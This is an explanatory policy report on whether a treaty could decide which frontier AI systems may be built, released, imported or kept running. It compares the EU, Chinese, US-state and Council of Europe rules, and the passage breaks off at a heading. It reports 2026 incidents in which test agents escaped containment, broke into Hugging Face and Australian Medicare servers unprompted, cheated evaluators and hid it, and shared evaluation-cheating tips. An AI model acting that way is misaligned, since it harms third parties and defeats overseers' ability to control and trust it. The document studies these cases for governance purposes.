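# Could an international treaty decide which frontier AI systems may be built, sold and used across borders, and what would it cover?

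## What would a treaty on the admissibility of frontier AI decide?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Which models count changes with every generation. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in May 2026: five from American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), one from Mistral in France and one from DeepSeek in China.

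No treaty decides which frontier AI systems anyone may build, sell or use. Silja Vöneky, a legal scholar in Freiburg, calls this a real peculiarity in the Sonntagsblatt interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, because states have treaties for other high-risk technologies, for example in space law and biosecurity. A treaty that filled the gap would decide whether, and on what conditions, a frontier AI system may be developed, released, brought into a country or kept in operation. This report calls that admissibility for convenience, but the term has no settled meaning in AI law, and lawyers mostly use it for whether a court may hear a claim or consider evidence.

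### Weights, compute and access

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which means using computers to calculate an output from the weights and some input.

Most users have hosted access, which means they use the model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. They reach it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can work through a task in many steps without a person approving each one.

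Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers use such figures as a stand-in for capability, and the EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

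### Four decisions

A state could leave one of the four decisions to a treaty and make the other three itself, so it matters which decision a proposal covers.

A regulator deciding whether to permit training has no model to test, so it must rely on the developer's plans for how much compute to use, in which data centre, and with what security. Sexton describes the abilities that emerge in frontier models as unpredictable. If that is right, the regulator is partly guessing about what matters most, which is what the model will be able to do. The advantage of deciding before training is that a refusal leaves no weights for anyone to steal or copy.

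By the time of release there is a model to examine, and release comes in degrees. Sexton notes that by May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had released their latest models, which were very good at both attacking and defending computer systems, only to selected companies and organisations, so that these could patch their software sooner. The two developers made that choice themselves. A public app is a wider release, and publishing the weights is the widest because the developer cannot take them back.

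Customs checks would do little to control which foreign AI systems enter a country. A company can open its hosted model to users there without shipping anything, a local firm can download published weights, or a manufacturer can build a foreign model into a product. In each case, the receiving state has to judge a system that another state may already have approved.

A state can review at any time whether a system may keep running. It might suspend a hosted model after an accident, or demand new tests after an update. This decision also covers models that a company runs only in-house, before any release or without one. Both of the main incidents described below involved models of this kind.

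### How a treaty binds

States make treaties in steps, and a government can stop partway. Negotiators agree on a text and governments sign it, but signing usually does not yet oblige a state to carry out the treaty. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules for treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

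Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. Many constitutions require a parliamentary vote first, and the United States requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present for treaties in the constitutional sense. Even after a state ratifies, the treaty may not take effect until other states do too. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because its text names 44 states that must all ratify and several have not. A party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it, though newspapers often use the word for any state that has signed.

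A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a provision on itself. For example, a government might accept a frontier AI treaty's rules on release but reserve the right to train models for its armed forces without restriction. The Vienna Convention bars reservations that conflict with a treaty's object and purpose, and drafters can also expressly forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its articles.

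Treaties usually put the details in a protocol or an annex. A protocol is a further treaty attached to an earlier one, and states join it separately. For the ozone layer, a framework convention of 1985 set out general duties, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on chemicals. An annex is part of the treaty itself and holds lists and figures, which the parties can often amend by a quicker procedure than the main text. A compute figure or a list of required tests would suit an annex, since either might be out of date within a year or two.

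These obligations would bind states. Companies such as OpenAI cannot ratify a treaty, and treaties do not ordinarily bind companies directly, so each party would have to put its obligations into national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention expressly requires each party to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the party itself to do, and to back that prohibition with criminal penalties. A frontier AI treaty would require each party to pass a statute creating or empowering an agency to license companies and fine them. Courts in some countries apply certain treaty provisions directly, but a licensing scheme needs officials, forms and budgets, which only national law can supply.

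A party's promise is therefore about as reliable as its agency, and a company based outside the treaty has no obligations under it until it wants something from a party, such as customers or chips. It is also unclear who would pay when things go wrong. Vöneky asks whether the company, the state or both would be liable if a model that came onto the market without rules caused massive damage across borders, and she does not think existing law settles this well enough.

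### Harm in a country that had no say

The basic argument for an international rule is that a system permitted in one country can do harm in another, whose people had no say in the decision. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a chapter by a French AI safety centre, notes that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so strict rules in the United States would not stop a developer under laxer rules from building something dangerous to everyone. It adds that a government that regulates alone may fear falling behind, and that standards fall if every government reasons this way. The chapter's examples of global harm, large-scale cyberattacks and economic disruption, were predictions, but actual break-ins occurred in the summer of 2026.

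In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on hard hacking exercises, with weaker safeguards than its public products have and with controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had got onto the internet in May and June, and that they had access again by 8 July. On 11 July they were running code on a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company on whose platform developers share models and datasets. Over the next days they reached dozens of servers, took limited private data and obtained credentials to the company's messaging platform. They did this without being told to, while looking for ways to pass the test.

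Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported on 26 August that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The independent evidence is therefore thinner for May and June, when the behaviour began.

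The case is weaker evidence about borders than it first appears. The agents harvested credentials from machines "across four regions", but "region" is a cloud-hosting term, and four regions need not mean four countries. The case is more useful for showing which decision a treaty would have to cover. The model behind most of the break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a treaty about release and sale would not have applied to it. A treaty that required permission to train models, or set rules on what a company may run in-house, might have. The agents also got out during a test, which complicates the case for testing before release. A treaty that orders more tests of dangerous abilities would also have to say how testers are to contain the models.

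The Australian case did cross a border, but the harm was smaller. OpenAI had set an agent to research public medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which is based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, puts the break-in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to OpenAI's later email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

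OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from the break-in to the notification. It dates the break-in to 18 June, probably because of the time difference.

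No Australian authority had admitted this agent to the country, and OpenAI had no reason to ask one, because it was not offering the agent to anybody there. An import rule, the most obvious tool for a country that builds no frontier models, would have made no difference. Germany had similar grounds for complaint, because OpenAI agents took over a wiki there and used it to swap tips on cheating in evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI defended itself partly by arguing that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

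The Australian government responded in November with plans for national legislation in 2027 that would make reporting mandatory and set up a regulator with power to impose significant penalties. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that for the time being they notified governments at their own discretion. An Australian statute can make notification mandatory, but it has much less control over admissibility, such as whether a company in San Francisco may run an agent with reduced safeguards and an internet connection.

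Arguably, neither incident calls for a treaty of this kind. Breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries, the known damage was modest, and much of the anger in Canberra was about the delay, which a duty to report would fix. After the Hugging Face case, US congressman Greg Casar demanded mandatory testing and incident disclosure, along with international co-operation (The National, 2026). Governments can start on most of these domestically. Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, suggests that emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground among states, and points to the channel for AI accidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026.

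The reply holds for harm that people can repair once they hear about it, but much less for an accident whose damage is done by the time the email arrives. OpenAI calls the July break-in a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. It has commercial reasons to say that its models are powerful and that its competitors' models soon will be, but the break-in did happen.

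### What moves

Lawyers disagree more about the prospects for a treaty than about the need for one. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that warnings from the heads of AI companies demand urgent international legal efforts. Vöneky thinks international lawyers can write fairly watertight rules once politicians agree on a goal or a red line, but that the political will is missing. She mentions the Antarctic Treaty, under which the important states share a goal and allow unannounced inspections of their research stations. Lee, who teaches law at Seoul National University, thinks comprehensive global regulation is difficult in such a fragmented world and warns that any agreement could take years.

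Even if states wanted such a treaty, there is a more basic doubt about whether they could enforce it. Unlike a research station in Antarctica, AI systems and the means to build them can move between countries. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, hosted models answer requests from almost anywhere, developers can rent computing power abroad, and researchers change countries. Each of the four decisions could be undermined in a different way. A developer who cannot get permission to train at home can look for a data centre under another government. If one country refuses a release, a rival elsewhere can still release something equivalent. If a state keeps a system out, its citizens may still use it over the internet. And it is unclear who should receive an order to shut down an open-weight model, since thousands of strangers may already have a copy.

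## Which rules already decide whether a frontier model may be built or sold?

The European Union, China and a few American states already have rules for frontier models or for the services built on them. Most of these rules apply once a company offers a model to other people, and they do little to regulate training or in-house use.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies directly in all 27 member states. It sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since August 2025, companies that put a new model of this kind on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

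Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that match the capabilities of the most advanced ones and could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes high capability in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the example model in the previous section, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, would exceed the threshold. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The provider may argue that the model is less dangerous than its compute suggests, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

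The provider of such a model has to test it, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and then assess and reduce the risks. It also has to report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. But it doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, and the Act sets no threshold that a model must pass. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, each company that signs agrees to set its own risk limit in advance and to hold back any model that exceeds it.

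The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, including through an API or as a download, wherever the provider is based. A provider outside the EU must usually appoint a representative in the EU before doing so.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model through an API or its source code. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

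The EU AI Act sets conditions for releasing a model and for bringing one in from abroad, and it lets the Commission decide afterwards whether the model may stay on the European market. Withdrawal works much better for a hosted model than for one whose weights have been published.

The Act does not require permission to train a model. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as systems used only for military, defence or national security. The Act therefore probably did not cover the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

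### Filing in China

China's rules come closer to requiring a licence for release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the company waits for the regulator to accept the filing before it launches the service.

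The Chinese system also has pass marks. Under a 2024 technical standard, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Most of them concern what a chatbot writes, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into servers.

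The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not determine who may train a model. They do apply to foreign services. The regulator can have these blocked if they break the rules, and it can order a domestic service to suspend operation. Because the filing requirement applies to services, it is less clear what a developer must do if it only posts weights for download.

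### Disclosure in American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

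A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report by the time it releases each new frontier model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

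The developer still decides whether to release a model. California's law goes further than the AI Act in one respect, because large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house. The state therefore gets some information about systems that nobody outside the company can use, but the law gives it no power to order the company to stop running them.

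New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The stricter bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a test of admissibility, although a vague one that courts would have had to define. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes as a condition of signing, and the final law relies on disclosure instead.

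### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join its treaties. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI.

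The convention covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning. Parties must apply their existing human rights commitments to AI, assess its risks, and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. It has no compute threshold and no category for frontier models. The closest it comes to regulating which systems are allowed is requiring each party to consider whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium, and each party makes that decision for itself.

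The convention is also not in force. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from the 15 member states that have signed individually.

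A frontier treaty would probably run into the same disputes that shaped this convention. The most contentious was whether the convention should require parties to regulate private companies. According to Hoxtell, the European Commission wanted companies covered by default, with a right for states to opt out. The Biden administration said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, because Congress had not yet settled its own approach to AI. Canada, Japan and the UK backed the US position, which largely prevailed. Each party chooses how to deal with other private companies but must declare its choice, a requirement the Commission secured.

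The declarations so far differ a good deal. Norway will apply the convention's main chapters to private companies, while Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures". The EU will meet its obligations through the AI Act, so ratification probably changes little for companies that already comply with the Act. Companies seem to have expected this, since Hoxtell notes that their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after a consolidated draft came out in July 2023.

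The two sides reversed positions on national security. American officials wanted the convention to cover it, partly because governments such as China's could not then join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree. EU governments had just insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they would not accept its inclusion in a treaty. The Americans eventually gave in. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that such activities still comply with international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) points out that the official commentary extends this exemption to any type of entity, so it could also cover a company working for an intelligence agency.

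Defence was simpler, because the Council of Europe's founding statute keeps national defence outside its remit. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (European Commission, 2025). Civil society groups had wanted firm obligations from the earliest stages, but officials feared that these would stifle innovation. The exception for testing could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, since a test in which agents take private data arguably interferes with someone's rights. Even so, the convention would affect an American company only if the United States ratified it and chose to apply it to private developers. Hoxtell considers ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration.

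Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds from the negotiating documents that the drafters lowered the level of protection during the negotiations. Many European governments preferred a weaker text that more countries would join, and they gave up little by accepting one because the AI Act would bind them anyway. This is a reasonable strategy for a first treaty, and the convention may yet enter into force and be made stricter through protocols. But two years after it opened for signature, the concessions have attracted many signatures and only one ratification. China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

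### The UN Panel and the Global Dialogue

China belongs to the United Nations, whose General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. Neither body can bind states or make rules for companies.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It writes annual reports and shorter briefs on AI outside the military field, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. Its reports must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so it can warn governments of a danger but not tell them what to do about it. The Panel depends largely on what others disclose. It noted in its preliminary report of July 2026 that existing safety tools often rely on limited test data from the companies themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

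The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first brief, in September 2026, dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. It uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could lead there: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three were present in a real system that summer. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, but it concludes that stopping the agents involved in the break-in does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

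The summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, says that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. If a treaty made admission depend on a test, the authority would need a way to check that the system had not gamed it. The Panel also observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is a good argument for sharing reports internationally, whatever states decide about licensing. The Panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but, in keeping with its mandate, recommended none of them.

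Governments can discuss such findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and calls the meeting the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate. Every government may take part on equal terms. Governments can use the Dialogue to compare national rules and look for common ground, but it cannot approve a model or order a state to refuse one. The next session is in New York in May 2027.

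States gave little sign at the first session that they were ready to negotiate a treaty on frontier models. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law in their statements, while the joint statement by the Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries) and China did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security. The recurring theme was access to the technology. In the written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Most governments would probably be reluctant to join a treaty that offered nothing on access.

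### No common test

No treaty in force appears to set a test that a frontier model must pass. The Council of Europe convention, the obvious candidate, has not entered into force and contains no such test. Some trade agreements mention AI. One of them, the 2020 Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, only commits its parties to try to promote ethical frameworks. The EU comes closest in practice, because its founding treaties allowed 27 states to hand decisions about market access to the Commission. But those states already had a common legislature and court, which parties to a global treaty would lack.

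Many governments would also have trouble applying a test if they agreed on one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment may miss work that governments keep secret, but a state that relies on confidential tests would still have to persuade others to trust the results.

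The largest gap is that none of the three sets of rules, the AI Act, California's and China's filing rules, requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. The AI Act can require a company to give notice during training, and California asks for information about in-house use.

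## Can a treaty control weights, methods and people that can move?

A frontier model's weights are a file, and files are easy to move. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 × 10¹² bits. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second, a copy can reach another country in 14 minutes.

Some published models are already larger. In *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes an open-weight model it released in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion weights in a four-bit format. Lambda, an American cloud company, puts the file at about 1.56 terabytes, which would take 21 minutes to send over the same link. It would also fit on a pocket-sized portable drive.

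A thief would probably have to transfer the weights more slowly to avoid notice. The 1.05-terabyte model takes about 23 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second and 97 days at 1 megabit per second. A developer that caps outgoing traffic from the servers that hold its weights therefore has more time to notice a theft, although a cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

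### Licensed copies and stolen ones

Developers sometimes send weights abroad openly, for example to a rented data centre closer to their customers. The sender, recipient and destination are then known, so a government can require a licence before the weights leave.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models (those with private weights) under export control in January 2025. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It gave 18 close allies preferential access and shut out countries under an arms embargo almost completely. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

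Parties to a treaty could agree on a common licence of this kind. It could allow weights to go only to data centres that meet a security standard, forbid the recipient to pass them on, and require the recipient to delete them when the licence expires. Deletion is hard to check, because a recipient can show that it deleted one copy but can't prove that no others exist.

Licensing wouldn't stop thieves, so parties would have to require developers to protect weights from the moment training produces something worth stealing. The EU AI Act already requires this of providers of the most capable models. After a theft, parties could prosecute the thief and forbid their data centres to run the stolen model. Data centres could look for it by comparing files with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the original file, but changing a single weight changes the code. Prosecution would also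 do little to deter a thief who works for a government outside the treaty.

### Publishing the weights

Parties have to act before an open-weight model is published, because nobody can recall the files afterwards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds that the developer loses the means to watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines.

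Developers also build new models from published weights. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, showed that it was an adaptation of DeepSeek V3. The Japanese government had partly funded it. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The drafters of a treaty restricting an open model would have to decide whether the restriction also covers models built from it, some of which might belong to the parties' own governments.

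Open weights have benefits, as AISI acknowledges. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, and no provider can change it without their consent. Some safety research also needs access to weights.

The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that open weights help with verification because researchers anywhere can inspect a model and test whether it meets a standard, so neither the United States nor China would have to take the other's word for it. This is an advantage over closed models, but a breach found after publication can't be undone. Giving the weights to foreign testers before publication would increase the advantage, but somebody would have to license and secure that transfer too.

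### A delay of months

How much a ban on releases would achieve depends on how soon developers outside the treaty could publish something equivalent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

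For hacking, AISI puts the gap at four to seven months. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

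The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, so it seemed to be narrowing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from AISI's numbers.

The true gap may also be larger than the usual benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, its four-month gap would really be nearly eight months. The post describes its data as imperfect.

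Open models don't necessarily match every advance at the frontier, either. In July, AISI and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested Kimi K3 on 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never ran code of its choice, the most serious result, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison is with those models' underlying capabilities rather than what customers get.

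If the parties kept a dangerous model from release but a capable developer elsewhere was willing to release one, a similar model would probably be available for download four months to a year later. An *Economist* leader in Mint likewise thinks the obstacles facing Chinese developers will delay them by "months, or a year at most". It adds that if America banned Chinese open models, their makers could support themselves from their home market.

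A gap of a few months can still be useful. AISI describes it as preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. The delay helps less when there is no software to patch. If a model could help somebody make a pathogen, for example, a country would hardly have time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

These estimates also come from a period in which the leading developers kept building new models. If a treaty stopped them, the developers trailing them would have fewer new models to learn from and might slow down. But they might also catch up after a few months and move ahead, and the most advanced systems would then be built in countries that had rejected the treaty's rules.

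A treaty on open release could cover most of the problem with relatively few members, provided China was one of them. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Chinese developers supply practically all the up-to-date open language models. An agreement without China would therefore cover very little.

There are signs that Beijing might accept some limits. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Chinese commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. "World-leading" language models could also face restrictions on use abroad. Alibaba has since released its latest flagship model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot have reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities. In Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source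 surge*, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, predicts that China will not want models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos to be open either.

China's motive matters, though, because a government that restricts exports to keep a strategic asset at home will still let its own agencies use the model freely, and it has not agreed that nobody should release it. The American position is also unsettled. In August the White House told AI companies that Chinese open-weight models would not go through its voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a report that officials preferred to ban particular Chinese models.

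### Two machines in a rack

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. To work at a useful speed, the chips have to hold the weights in their own fast memory, so a very large model needs several expensive chips working together. Some argue that if the treaty's parties controlled those chips, it would matter less who had the weights.

Kimi K3 is a good test of this because it is among the largest open models. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. The model barely fits in one eight-chip B300 machine, and with NVIDIA's B200 chips it needs at least 16. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* includes a recipe that uses 32 of the older H200 chips.

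Users can manage with fewer chips than the recipes suggest. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes the model running on 16 H200s in two machines, half the number in the recipes. Each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight hold about 1.13 terabytes, which is less than the size of the model file, and 16 hold 2.26 terabytes.

Kimi K3 needs too much hardware to run on a laptop, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could obtain the one or two machines required, and cloud companies rent out machines of this class. The hardware needed for a given level of capability also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

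Chip controls are more useful against large-scale use, because running thousands of agents at once or training a successor takes far more than 16 chips. But the controls still depend on chips staying where governments want them. The Straits Times reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot in July of illegally acquiring advanced NVIDIA chips.

### Learning from another model's answers

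A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The new model learns to behave like the original on the kinds of question the developer asked, but is not a full copy. It is often smaller and cheaper to run.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be one reason Kimi K3 does relatively badly at hacking. That would make sense if the American models refused most hacking questions, since Kimi K3 couldn't have learned from answers they never gave. But this is conjecture, and differences in data or computing power could also explain the gap.

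An export licence for weights would not prevent distillation, because no weights cross a border. Parties could instead require companies that sell hosted access to check who their customers are and look for bulk collection of answers. But a customer can spread the questions over many accounts, and a business that processes millions of documents may look much the same as one collecting answers for distillation. Once collected, the answers are as easy to pass on as any other text.

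If the original model has public weights, there is no provider to notice distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* gives fear of distillation as one reason leading American developers don't publish even their older models. The only complete protection is to let no outsider use the model, which also denies outsiders its benefits.

### What researchers carry

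Much of the know-how for building a frontier model is in internal documents, code and the heads of employees who can resign, rather than in the weights. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, observe that the leading developers rely on trade secrets rather than patents, because a patent would reveal how their methods work.

Under the American "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If an engineer in California explains a controlled process to an Indian colleague in the same office, their employer may need the same licence as for sending the plans to India. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees, and it doesn't cover published information or basic research that scientists intend to publish.

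Export controls can affect a company's own staff. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models applied to foreign nationals in the United States. A second letter two weeks later exempted the company's foreign employees, but only for one of the two models.

A treaty could turn this into a common rule. Parties might list certain unpublished training methods, let researchers from other parties work with them freely, and require a licence for everyone else. But the licence requirement would affect many people. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, estimates in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers. He doesn't explain there how he arrived at the number, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

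Abecassis and colleagues measured something different. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers who list machine learning as a field on Google Scholar either came from a country other than the United States and China or worked in one. The 87 would include an American professor in Toronto but not a Chinese engineer in San Francisco. Citation counts also favour academics with long careers over the people who currently train frontier models. Still, the figure shows that a large part of the field has ties to countries outside the United States and China.

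From this, Abecassis and colleagues draw the hopeful conclusion that middle-sized powers could "call home" enough researchers to build frontier models together. A government that stayed outside a treaty could make the same offer. A strict licensing rule might even help it recruit, by making foreign researchers unwelcome where they are. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing Stanford's AI Index, report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

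### A ban on research

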